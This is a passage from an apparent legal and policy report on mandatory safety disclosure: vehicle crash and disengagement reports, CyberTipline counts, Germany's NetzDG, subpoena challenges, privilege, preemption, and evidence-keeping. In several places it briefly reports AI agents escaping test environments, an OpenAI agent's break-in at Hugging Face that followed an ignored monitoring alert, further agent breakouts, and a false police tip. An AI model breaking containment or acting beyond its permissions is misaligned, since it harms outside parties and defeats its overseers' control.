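Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to disclose. That saves paperwork, but if a company files nothing, NHTSA can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had submitted some reports months late. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection problem and said it had fixed it, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA does not appear to have published the audit's results.

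### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed a report the next day and another on October 11. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, neither mentioned the dragging, and Cruise first described it in an updated report on November 3. But Cruise had sent NHTSA a video of the whole incident before filing the first report. Without the video, the agency would have had only a written account of a car that hit someone and stopped.

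Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, then a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA in September 2024. That November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine over its false report to NHTSA. These sums were small for a company in which General Motors had invested billions, and losing permission to operate was much more expensive. Fortune (2024) reported that California withdrew Cruise's license for driverless cars, and that Cruise suspended its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 cars. State officials acted partly because they believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

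The settlement with NHTSA also filled some of the gaps in the general order. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many vehicles it was running and how many miles they had driven in each zip code. It also had to report software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. So NHTSA knew how to ask for the figures needed to calculate a crash rate, but it demanded them from a company that had already filed incomplete reports rather than from the whole industry. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, which left little time for the data to be useful.

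### California's count of human takeovers

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report "disengagements". A disengagement happens when the software detects a failure or the human test driver has to take over immediately for safety. Companies also report how far their test cars have driven, so readers can calculate a rate. The latest annual reports cover more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026).

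The reports gave the public a rare view of secretive projects. Apple never unveiled a self-driving car and eventually gave up on building one, but its filings showed that it had a test fleet and how far the cars drove each year.

The takeover figures were much less reliable, because companies disagreed about when safety required a takeover. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, said in an early filing that its drivers took control thousands of times for routine reasons. It replayed takeovers in a simulator to decide which had been necessary for safety, and left the routine ones out of its count.

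Apple initially reported almost every time a human took over from one of its self-driving cars, so the cars seemed to need help more than once a mile. In July 2018 it began to report only "important" disengagements, and the reported rate fell to about one every 2,000 miles. A drop that large and sudden must have come mostly from the change in what Apple counted.

Comparisons were even less reliable because companies tested in different places. A car on a quiet suburban road needs less help than one in central San Francisco, and the reports did not adjust for this. The reports were the state's best-known measure of driverless cars, but they covered only vehicles with testing permits. Waymo carries paying passengers under a different permit, so its cars, the best known in the state, were mostly missing.

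The state has moved away from the measure. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* described a December draft that would replace annual disengagement reports with reports of specific incidents. The final rules, which the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, appear to keep that change. The Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the new rules cover hard braking and immobilization, when a vehicle gets stuck.

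A car's sensors can record a hard stop without anyone deciding whether it was important. If the state applies one threshold to every company, the new figures should be easier to compare. They will still need interpretation, since a car programmed to be cautious might brake hard for a plastic bag. The DMV can also now respond to bad figures by restricting a company's fleet size, speed or operating area without taking away its permit.

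### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Federal law requires American internet companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when they become aware of it. A 2024 law extended the duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes them available to the police. Companies have no general duty to search for CSAM, and they decide most of what a report contains.

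NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 of these as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, and alerted the police to them. These alerts are the strongest case for the scheme, and they depend on the details in each report.

The totals can change sharply even when the amount of abuse does not. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, about a twelvefold increase. NCMEC attributes the rise to the new legal duty to report and thinks the higher figure is more realistic.

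The AI-related reports caused more confusion. NCMEC received 67,000 in 2024, then 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times published the new figure under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. About 380,000 of the 485,000 came from Amazon, and in January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had been scanning material from the public web for known abuse images before training AI models on it.

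In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blamed the reporting form as well as Amazon. The form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked whether they were reporting an AI-generated image, a text request for one, or an old photograph in a training dataset. The three kinds of report looked the same unless the company added an explanation.

Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, understood from Bloomberg's story that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of copies of real abuse images. That turned out to be wrong too. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) reported that it had reviewed all 1,098,047 of its training-data reports from 2025 and found that only 4,376 were CSAM and the other 99.6% were false positives.

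Amazon had set its scanner to flag even weak matches so that it wouldn't miss anything. Because it had scanned billions of items, even a false-alarm rate below 0.1% produced far more false reports than real ones, as can happen with crisis referrals. The company retracted the false reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000" AI-related reports, down from the 1.5 million published in the spring. NCMEC doesn't explain the change on the page, but Amazon's retraction would account for most of it.

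The same checkbox also produced an undercount. Between 2023 and 2025, companies used it to mark about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000.

Investigators could use none of Amazon's original reports, because they contained no location or suspect. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, an Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had designed its systems not to collect this information. More than 90% of the 135,000 reports from xAI were also unusable at first. About half of the AI-related reports that remain in NCMEC's total don't explain how the AI was used. NCMEC has not published the share of AI-related reports that helped the police, but it must be far smaller than the original total of 1.5 million suggested.

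Reporting improved once people examined companies individually. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published NCMEC's criticisms of eight companies. The dating app Grindr, for example, sent 111,000 reports in 2025, but only 4% gave any location, compared with 35% the year before. By August all eight had made "substantive" changes, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people check suspected images before it reports them, and xAI resent its old reports with more information about the users.

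The committee credits its own inquiry, and NCMEC agrees. But NCMEC had also noted improvements at Amazon, Grindr and xAI in early 2026, so Bloomberg's story and NCMEC's private complaints may have had some effect before Grassley wrote to the companies.

### Complaint counts in Germany

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect in October 2017. It required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts, such as threats or Nazi propaganda, within 24 hours of a complaint. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish complaint and removal numbers every six months.

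For the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000 complaints. Facebook reported 886 complaints, covering 1,704 posts, although it had far more German users than Twitter. A reader who trusted these figures would have thought Facebook had almost no illegal content.

Most of the difference came from how each platform let people complain. YouTube and Twitter offered the NetzDG as an option when a user flagged a post. Facebook put its NetzDG form on a separate page that was hard to find, and didn't count complaints made through the ordinary "report" button, even if the post was illegal.

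In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete report. The office concluded that the report gave the public a distorted picture of how much illegal content Facebook had and how it handled complaints. Facebook replied that the law was unclear, which was partly true, since companies had interpreted the same duty differently. But Facebook had chosen an interpretation that produced a much lower number, and the result was clearly implausible.

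The count was most useful for revealing its own weakness, because 886 complaints might have seemed reasonable if Facebook had been the only company to report. The fine also depended on officials being able to examine how Facebook's complaint system worked, since nobody could have proved the undercount from the published total.

In 2021 Germany amended the NetzDG to require networks to explain large changes in their figures since earlier reports and to make their complaint forms easy to find. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of that law, and the European Commission has issued standard templates so that companies count in the same categories.

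### What made a count useful

The four schemes suggest that a count needs a fixed definition, a denominator (such as miles driven), access to the records behind it, and a penalty for false reports, though none of the schemes had all of these.

| Scheme | Fixed definition | Denominator | Access to records | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-vehicle crashes | Mostly, but it changed in 2025 | No | NHTSA can demand them | Civil fines, and prosecution for false statements |
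| Disengagements | No | Miles driven | Seldom used to check the count | Possible loss of the testing permit |
| CyberTipline | Not for AI-related reports | No | Only what the company sends, unless police or Congress ask for more | Fines for knowingly failing to report |
| NetzDG complaints | Not at first | No | The regulator could examine the complaint system | Fines for incomplete reports |

A mandatory count needs a definition before the counting starts. Apple reported its mileage accurately, as far as anyone knows, but readers still couldn't learn much from its miles per takeover because Apple changed what counted as a takeover halfway through the year. A definition works best when it depends on something a machine or an outsider can observe, such as an air bag going off.

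Access to records probably matters more than the size of the fine. NHTSA could show that Cruise's report was incomplete because the agency had the video. People found Amazon's error by comparing its reports with the images. The law that governs the CyberTipline sets large fines, but only for companies that knowingly fail to report. A company can avoid them by sending far too many reports with too little information, and until 2026 this had few consequences.

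The crisis-referral laws in California, Oregon and Washington currently do worse than the crash-reporting scheme on most of these conditions. Because they don't define what counts as one referral, an operator could copy Facebook's approach and choose the definition that gives the lowest number. Comparing similar companies might expose this, as it did in Germany, but only if the others count referrals in roughly the same way. California could still define the term before its first reports are due.

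## On what grounds can a company refuse or narrow a demand?

A company can rarely refuse a demand for safety records altogether, but it can often narrow one. Courts let investigators request almost anything relevant to their work, but are much more suspicious of laws that make a company publish its opinions and of investigations that punish someone for speaking.

No AI developer appears to have asked a court to cancel any of the 2026 demands from the FTC or the states. Most of the leading decisions therefore come from other industries, including salt, social media and banking.

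### The Morton Salt test

American courts judge most agency demands by the test the Supreme Court set in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and the producers had filed reports showing that they complied. Four years later, without evidence of a new violation, the FTC used section 6 of the FTC Act to demand far more detailed reports. Two companies refused, arguing that the FTC had no power to require them.

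The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FTC. It held that a demand is lawful if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The companies had complained of a "fishing expedition", and the Court assumed that it was one but still upheld the demand. It compared an agency to a grand jury, which may investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. Companies also can't claim the right against self-incrimination to protect their records, as the Court had explained in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946).

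An AI developer's best argument under this test is probably that consumer-protection law doesn't cover a model no consumer has used. But judges usually don't decide that question when a company challenges a demand, because the agency is still collecting the facts that would settle it. The argument is more likely to succeed later, as a defense to a lawsuit, but by then the agency has the records.

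The Court also expects a company to ask the agency for reasonable changes before complaining to a judge that a demand is excessive. The salt companies never asked, so the Court wouldn't consider their complaints about cost. A developer should therefore tell investigators early how many logs it holds and what a search would involve. If the investigators refuse to compromise, the developer will have a record to show the judge.

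An agency cannot demand anything it likes by calling it a report. One of the salt companies warned that the FTC might next make carmakers "report" by handing over cars, and the Court replied that the FTC's power did not extend nearly that far. A 6(b) order for a copy of a model's weights might fail for the same reason. Many state courts apply a similar test to subpoenas from attorneys general.

### Answering an investigator and publishing a report

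The First Amendment protects companies' speech, including their right to stay silent, but it rarely helps a company resist an ordinary subpoena. A company doesn't express a view by handing over an existing log, and it doesn't deliver a message to the public by giving a factual answer only to an investigator. A law that requires a company to write and publish a report is easier to challenge.

Whether a company can defeat a disclosure law on First Amendment grounds depends largely on how strictly the court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work. Commercial speech, such as advertising, normally gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest. The most lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, applies when a law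 requires commercial speech to include purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a state social media law, AB 587. The law required large platforms to tell the attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and drug distribution, and how many posts they had flagged in each category. Leaving out required information could cost $15,000 per violation per day.

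The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* and upheld the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that the reports weren't advertisements and that deciding whether a post about election fraud is misinformation means taking a political position. California had argued that platforms only had to describe their existing policies, but the court found that this didn't turn opinions into commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirements to report definitions, related policies and statistics. It left open whether the state could require platforms to publish their terms of service or explain how they handle complaints. In February 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce the blocked provisions.

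In that case, the court treated the figures as no less controversial than the definitions, because a platform can't count its hate-speech posts without first deciding what hate speech is.

### Why a crisis count may survive

On November 9, 2026, the same appeals court ruled on business groups' challenge to two 2023 California climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report their own greenhouse-gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

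The court found two other requirements probably unconstitutional. One covered emissions by a company's suppliers and customers, which the company would often have to estimate from industry averages. The other required reports on climate-related financial risks, which involve predictions about future laws and lawsuits as well as judgments about how a business should respond. The decisions suggest how courts might treat similar AI requirements.

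| What the company must disclose | Ninth Circuit's preliminary view | Closest AI requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Its own emissions and those from purchased energy | Probably constitutional | A yearly count of crisis referrals |
| Emissions by suppliers and customers | Probably unconstitutional | A hypothetical duty to estimate harm from other companies' apps that use its model |
| Climate-related financial risks | Probably unconstitutional | Published assessments of catastrophic risk |
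| Definitions of hate speech and misinformation | Probably unconstitutional | A hypothetical duty to define political bias in a chatbot |

A referral count describes what an operator's own software did last year. Operators have to decide which messages count as suicidal, but that decision isn't partisan in the way that defining misinformation is. Under intermediate scrutiny, California would have to show that the count directly helps the public, which is hard because good and bad software can produce the same total. Requiring a measured detection rate as well would probably make the law easier to defend.

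SB 53, California's frontier-AI law, is more open to challenge where it requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. Judging whether a model could help kill more than 50 people is partly a prediction, like estimating how climate change will affect a company's profits. The state could answer that developers test for such abilities and can report the results as facts. SB 53 also lets each company design its own framework, and several companies published one before any law required it. The requirement to report incidents is less open to challenge, because companies mainly have to give a date and describe what happened.

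A company may be able to challenge a requirement to write an assessment as compelled speech, even if the assessment would stay confidential. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made online businesses assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content. The attorney general could have requested the assessments, but the public would not have seen them. The court still objected to making companies write them. AEI, a think tank, describes that decision and *X Corp.* as two defeats for California over compelled speech. The same objection could apply to the confidential summaries of internal-use risks that SB 53 requires, but it would not apply to a subpoena for assessments a company had already written.

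All of this could change because the climate ruling came before any trial, and the lower court must still decide whether the valid parts of the emissions law can be separated from the invalid ones. Morrison Foerster warns that if they can't, the whole law will probably be blocked. Companies had to comply in the meantime because their first reports were due the day after the ruling, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

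Other courts may give the states more leeway. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, thinks the Supreme Court is moving toward treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial. That would bring many more reporting laws under the lenient *Zauderer* test.

### Demands that punish speech

Even a relevant and clearly written demand is unlawful if officials send it to punish the recipient for protected speech. The recipient must show that it engaged in such speech, that the demand would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the demand. Causation is usually the hardest to prove, because officials seldom admit a retaliatory motive.

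Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit, had unusually good evidence that two state investigations of it were retaliatory. In 2023 it reported that advertisements on X were appearing beside extremist posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations. Federal judges in Washington blocked both investigations, finding that they were probably retaliation, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. An appeals court upheld the order against Texas in May 2025.

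That month the FTC sent Media Matters its own civil investigative demand, as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. The demand covered the group's budgets, all its studies of online advertising, the data and code needed to repeat them, and its communications about labeling content as hate speech or misinformation, according to an order from the D.C. Circuit (2025). A judge blocked the demand in August. Two of three appeals judges refused to lift the block in October, while the third called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*. The FTC warned that the decision could endanger government investigations more broadly.

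The case ended without a final ruling. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, along with similar ones to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported that the agency had just settled what it called related claims against advertisers. Media Matters (2026) says instead that the FTC expected to lose after a difficult hearing and wanted to avoid a damaging precedent. Both explanations may be true. In its settlement with Media Matters, the FTC promised never to send the group a similar demand.

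Courts rarely block an agency demand before the agency has tried to enforce it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, called such rulings almost unheard of.

Anthropic would struggle to make the same argument, because OpenAI received a similar demand and both companies had serious incidents. It would need evidence like the public statements in the Media Matters case, in which officials linked the investigation to their political opponents. METR would be a more natural plaintiff, because it publishes research on AI companies, but it would still have to prove that the FTC was interested in it because of that research rather than its knowledge of developers' incidents.

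### Taking a state subpoena to federal court

States usually argue that a company can challenge a subpoena only in state court, and only after the attorney general tries to enforce it. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument for at least some cases.

First Choice is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2023 the state's attorney general demanded 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses and employers of most of its donors, although the office had received no complaints about the group. First Choice sued in federal court two days before the deadline. Lower courts dismissed the case because no state judge had yet ordered the group to hand anything over.

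The U.S. Supreme Court found that the demand was already causing harm, because donors who fear exposure may stop giving as soon as they hear about it, even if no one enforces it. The attorney general's promise of confidentiality didn't solve the problem, since some donors were worried about the attorney general. The Court also pointed out that a group forced to start in state court could lose there and then be barred from raising the same claim in federal court.

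King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the decision a potentially powerful tool for anyone who receives a demand that burdens speech or association. However, the Court decided only that First Choice could sue, not that the subpoena was invalid. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* says recipients still need facts showing real harm or an excessive demand.

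An AI developer would have difficulty finding a harm comparable to the loss of donors. The cost of searching through logs probably isn't enough, because under older decisions a company with that kind of complaint must wait until the government goes to court. Alabama's request for the name of every OpenAI employee who has raised a safety concern comes closer, because OpenAI could argue that staff will stop raising concerns if the government collects their names. But engineers who complain to a manager aren't members of a political cause, and some might welcome a call from an investigator.

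### Legal privilege

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications that a company and its lawyers exchange so the company can get legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The other side can sometimes obtain this material if it has a substantial need and no other reasonable source, but the lawyers' opinions are much better protected.

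Neither rule protects the underlying facts. In the leading case, *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court ruled that the questionnaires were privileged, but that the government could ask the same managers what they had done. Likewise, an engineer who tells a lawyer that a model escaped its test environment can keep the conversation private but can't refuse to tell investigators about the escape. The model's logs aren't privileged either, because software created them in the ordinary course of the test.

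Whether a company can withhold the results of a safety test directed by its lawyers depends largely on the test's purpose. Suppose a bereaved family has sued a chatbot maker, and the company's lawyers hire specialists to repeat the dangerous conversations to help them judge whether to settle. The specialists' report is probably protected. But if the company would have run the same test anyway to decide whether to release a model, copying a lawyer into the emails won't protect the results. A test required by SB 53 or the company's own safety framework also has an obvious purpose besides legal advice.

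In data breach cases, where companies routinely have outside experts report to their lawyers, courts have worked out when a company can withhold those reports. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers hired Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate. A judge ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing, because the bank couldn't show that the report would have been different without the threat of lawsuits. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for the same kind of work, and it had sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

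After its 2013 data breach, Target ran two investigations. One team investigated the breach for business purposes, and another helped the lawyers prepare for litigation. In 2015 a judge let Target withhold most of the second team's work, noting that customers could learn how the breach happened from the first team's work. An AI developer could use the same arrangement after an incident, and investigators would still get an ordinary technical account.

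Whether attorney-client privilege protects a communication with more than one purpose also depends on where the case is heard. In the Ninth Circuit, legal advice must be the primary purpose. The D.C. Circuit has protected an internal investigation because legal advice was one of its significant purposes. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the disagreement, then dismissed the case in January 2023 without deciding it. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so they will often face the Ninth Circuit's stricter rule in federal court.

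A company can lose privilege over a document by sharing it. Most federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, don't let a company give a privileged report to one government agency and withhold it from everyone else. If OpenAI sent Alabama its lawyers' analysis of the Hugging Face break-in to win goodwill, private plaintiffs could probably demand it too.

### Trade secrets, security and users' privacy

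A company can't refuse a subpoena or discovery request outright just because the material contains trade secrets, which are valuable information it takes reasonable steps to keep from competitors. Judges normally order the company to hand over the relevant material and limit who may read it, since the harm comes from competitors learning the secret, not from an investigator knowing it. Confidentiality therefore addresses the company's concern much better than it addressed the concerns of First Choice's donors.

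Publishing a trade secret can destroy its value, so a law that requires publication may amount to taking property without paying for it. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists. The companies had protected their recipes carefully, and the state couldn't show that publishing the lists was necessary.

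xAI made a similar argument against AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train generative AI. The summary must address 12 topics. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had described its secrets too generally. It hadn't claimed, for example, that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that the claim was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", which leaves room for a more specific one. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. This weakens xAI's claim that any summary would give away something valuable.

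xAI also argued that the law compelled speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, as the Ninth Circuit later did for companies' own emissions. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that the ruling only denied emergency relief and didn't uphold the law. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief supporting greater transparency, which argues that the companies control almost all information about how their systems work. The outcome matters beyond training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, regards the complaint as a preview of constitutional arguments worth watching.

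Some safety records are dangerous as well as valuable. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may contain correct instructions, and a log of a break-in may reveal a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed. Companies and investigators usually agree on one of three compromises for such material:

- **Redaction.** The company blacks out the dangerous or secret passages and explains why. SB 53 allows this in the documents that developers must publish, but they have to keep the full text for five years.
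- **Restricted access.** Investigators or experts read the material on a computer that the company controls, often without an internet connection, and can't take copies away.
- **De-identification.** The company removes names and other details that identify users, usually from a sample instead of the whole collection, as the court required for the ChatGPT logs.

Each compromise relies on the company to some extent. If it redacts too much, the reader may not know what to challenge. Restricted access can also go wrong. In the newspapers' copyright case, OpenAI let the plaintiffs search its training data on virtual machines that it ran. In November 2024, its engineers accidentally erased part of the plaintiffs' work, which had taken many hours. A neutral expert can help by reading the full record and telling the judge whether the redactions are justified.

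Users' privacy could become a stronger objection if courts apply the Stored Communications Act to chatbots. This law generally prevents email and messaging providers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, and in practice the government needs a warrant to get them. An attorney general's subpoena would then usually not be enough to obtain conversations. OpenAI's version of this argument did not persuade Judge Corley in the Tumbler Ridge case. A company can always hand over conversations if the user consents or, in many cases, if a dead user's family does, so the objection would mostly protect people who aren't involved in the lawsuit.

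### Federal preemption

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, including any that compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws on the list.

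An executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court, an agency with power from Congress, or Congress itself to block one. In its order, the administration told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones. But Congress gave that agency authority over communications networks, not AI, so a court might well reject the standard.

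As of early December 2026, the task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the crisis-referral laws. It could argue that California is regulating the whole country's AI industry, a power the Constitution reserves to Congress. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The First Amendment objections to published risk assessments look more promising. The administration also weakened its own case against reporting duties in October, when its Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose far more incidents than SB 53 covers.

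Congress could settle the matter with a statute, but it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and no later preemption bill appears to have become law. The executive order asked for a draft bill that would not preempt state child-safety laws. Such a bill could spare the parts of SB 243 that protect minors, but it is unclear whether the law's overall referral count, which includes adults, would survive.

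A ban on state AI laws would most directly threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit requirement, because each applies specifically to AI developers. Alabama's subpoena relies on a deceptive practices law that covers businesses in general, so it would probably survive unless Congress also shielded AI companies from general consumer law. Claims over defective products and wrongful death, and the discovery that comes with them, would probably survive for the same reason.

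Congress can limit a state's power to investigate companies without ending its power to sue them. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), New York's attorney general wanted to know whether national banks were discriminating in their mortgage lending. The Supreme Court ruled that federal banking law prevented him from demanding the banks' records with his own subpoenas, but not from suing them under state law and getting records through discovery. If Congress gave AI developers similar protection, an attorney general could not get internal test results until after filing a lawsuit, and would need enough evidence from users, journalists or former employees to file one.

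## Does the threat of disclosure change what companies record?

A company that can't refuse a disclosure demand can still affect what investigators find, because its managers decide what staff test, write down and keep. Judges have found that Google let employees delete messages it had a duty to preserve, and Meta's researchers allege that its lawyers steered them away from evidence about children. No court appears to have found that an AI developer skipped a safety test because it feared disclosure.

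If the threat of disclosure leads companies to record less, they will probably cut back most on staff messages and research on users. They are less likely to cut back on test results and logs, because developers need them to build their products.

### When it pays not to know

A written finding about a risk can be used in court as evidence that a company's product was dangerous and that the company knew. In California, for example, a jury can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded people's safety. Managers who want to avoid creating such evidence can cancel tests, ask staff to report results only in conversation, or have lawyers direct the work so that the company can claim privilege.

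Not knowing about a risk only partly protects a company, though. A negligence case depends on what a careful company would have known, so a failure to test can be evidence of carelessness. In a strict product liability case, the plaintiff may not have to prove that the company knew of the risk.

Suppose a chatbot maker thinks there is a 10% chance that its product has a dangerous fault. A test that would reliably find the fault costs $1 million. If the company leaves a fault in place, it will later pay $50 million in damages, or $200 million if its own records prove that it knew. These figures are invented.

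| Choice | Expected cost if a repair costs $5 million | Expected cost if a repair costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $5 million | $5 million |
| Test, and repair any fault | $1.5 million | $11 million |
| Test, and ignore any fault | $21 million | $21 million |

The company saves money by testing if the repair is cheap, but saves money by not testing if the repair is expensive, such as dropping a feature that keeps people chatting. A $10 million penalty for skipping the test would make testing the less expensive choice even then, because it would raise the cost of not testing from $5 million to $15 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would raise that cost to only $6 million, which is too little to change the company's choice.

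Secrecy alone wouldn't solve the problem either. If the company could hide the test result from every court, testing and then ignoring the fault would cost it $6 million, so it would still have no financial reason to make the expensive repair. A real company also has to consider its reputation and its customers' safety, but managers under pressure to release a product may give these little weight.

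### What the law can require

American law punishes destroying evidence much more severely than failing to create it. Courts can sanction companies for deliberately wiping files, and anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. These rules don't require an engineer to write a memo about a worrying result.

The frameworks required by SB 53 and the audits required by SB 1119 partly fill this gap, but Arnold and Llerena's warning about missing minimum standards still applies.

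In its 2025 chatbot orders, the FTC asked each company how it looked for harm, so a company that hadn't looked would have had to say so under oath. The embarrassment might also persuade managers to start testing before the next order arrives.

AI developers also have commercial reasons to keep records. They can't improve a model without measuring it, and their software records what an agent does whether or not anyone is worried about a lawsuit. A company could delete these logs sooner, but it would then have less material for fixing faults and training later models.

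Staff judgments are easier to keep off the record than automated logs. OpenAI's monitoring system would have recorded the June 27 alert that preceded the Hugging Face break-in even if nobody had written about it. But the on-call staff's reasons for letting the run continue might exist only in a chat. If employees had discussed the alert by phone to avoid leaving evidence, the next engineer on duty and any investigator would have known less about the danger.

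Developers have kept disclosing incidents despite the subpoenas. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI and other firms revealed further agent breakouts after the Hugging Face case. These disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found the incident. Fear of liability could explain this pattern, but so could slow detection, which caused most of the delay in the case of Anthropic's false police tip.

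### Google's disappearing chats

In 2008 Google made its internal chats "off the record" by default, so the system deleted them after 24 hours. In the memo announcing the change, managers mentioned the company's legal and regulatory troubles and asked staff to think carefully before writing. When lawsuits later required Google to preserve evidence, it left each employee to decide which chats to save.

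In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing a case about Google's app store, found that Google had failed to keep relevant chats. He later told jurors they could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google. The games company Epic won the case that December.

Judge Amit Mehta reached a similar view in 2024 in the Justice Department's case about internet search. Mehta wrote that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively," not to create bad evidence. Employees also copied lawyers into ordinary business emails to make the messages look privileged. Mehta did not penalize Google for the lost chats because the government had won on the main issue without them. In 2025 a third judge, Leonie Brinkema, criticized the same practices in a case about online advertising.

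This is strong evidence that the prospect of litigation can change what a large technology company records, because three judges examined the practice and Google's own memo linked it to legal risk. The cases concerned competition, so they don't show that Google avoided studying a danger to users. The tactic also had limits, since Google lost all three cases at least in part and the plaintiffs could still use contracts, market data and surviving messages.

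The lesson about chats applies to AI developers, including Google, because they use the same kinds of messaging software. In January 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department announced that they would update their standard demands to make clear that companies must preserve disappearing messages. A company now has little excuse for leaving automatic deletion on after a demand arrives, but it can still delete chats every day before it has reason to expect an investigation or a lawsuit.

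### Meta's research on children

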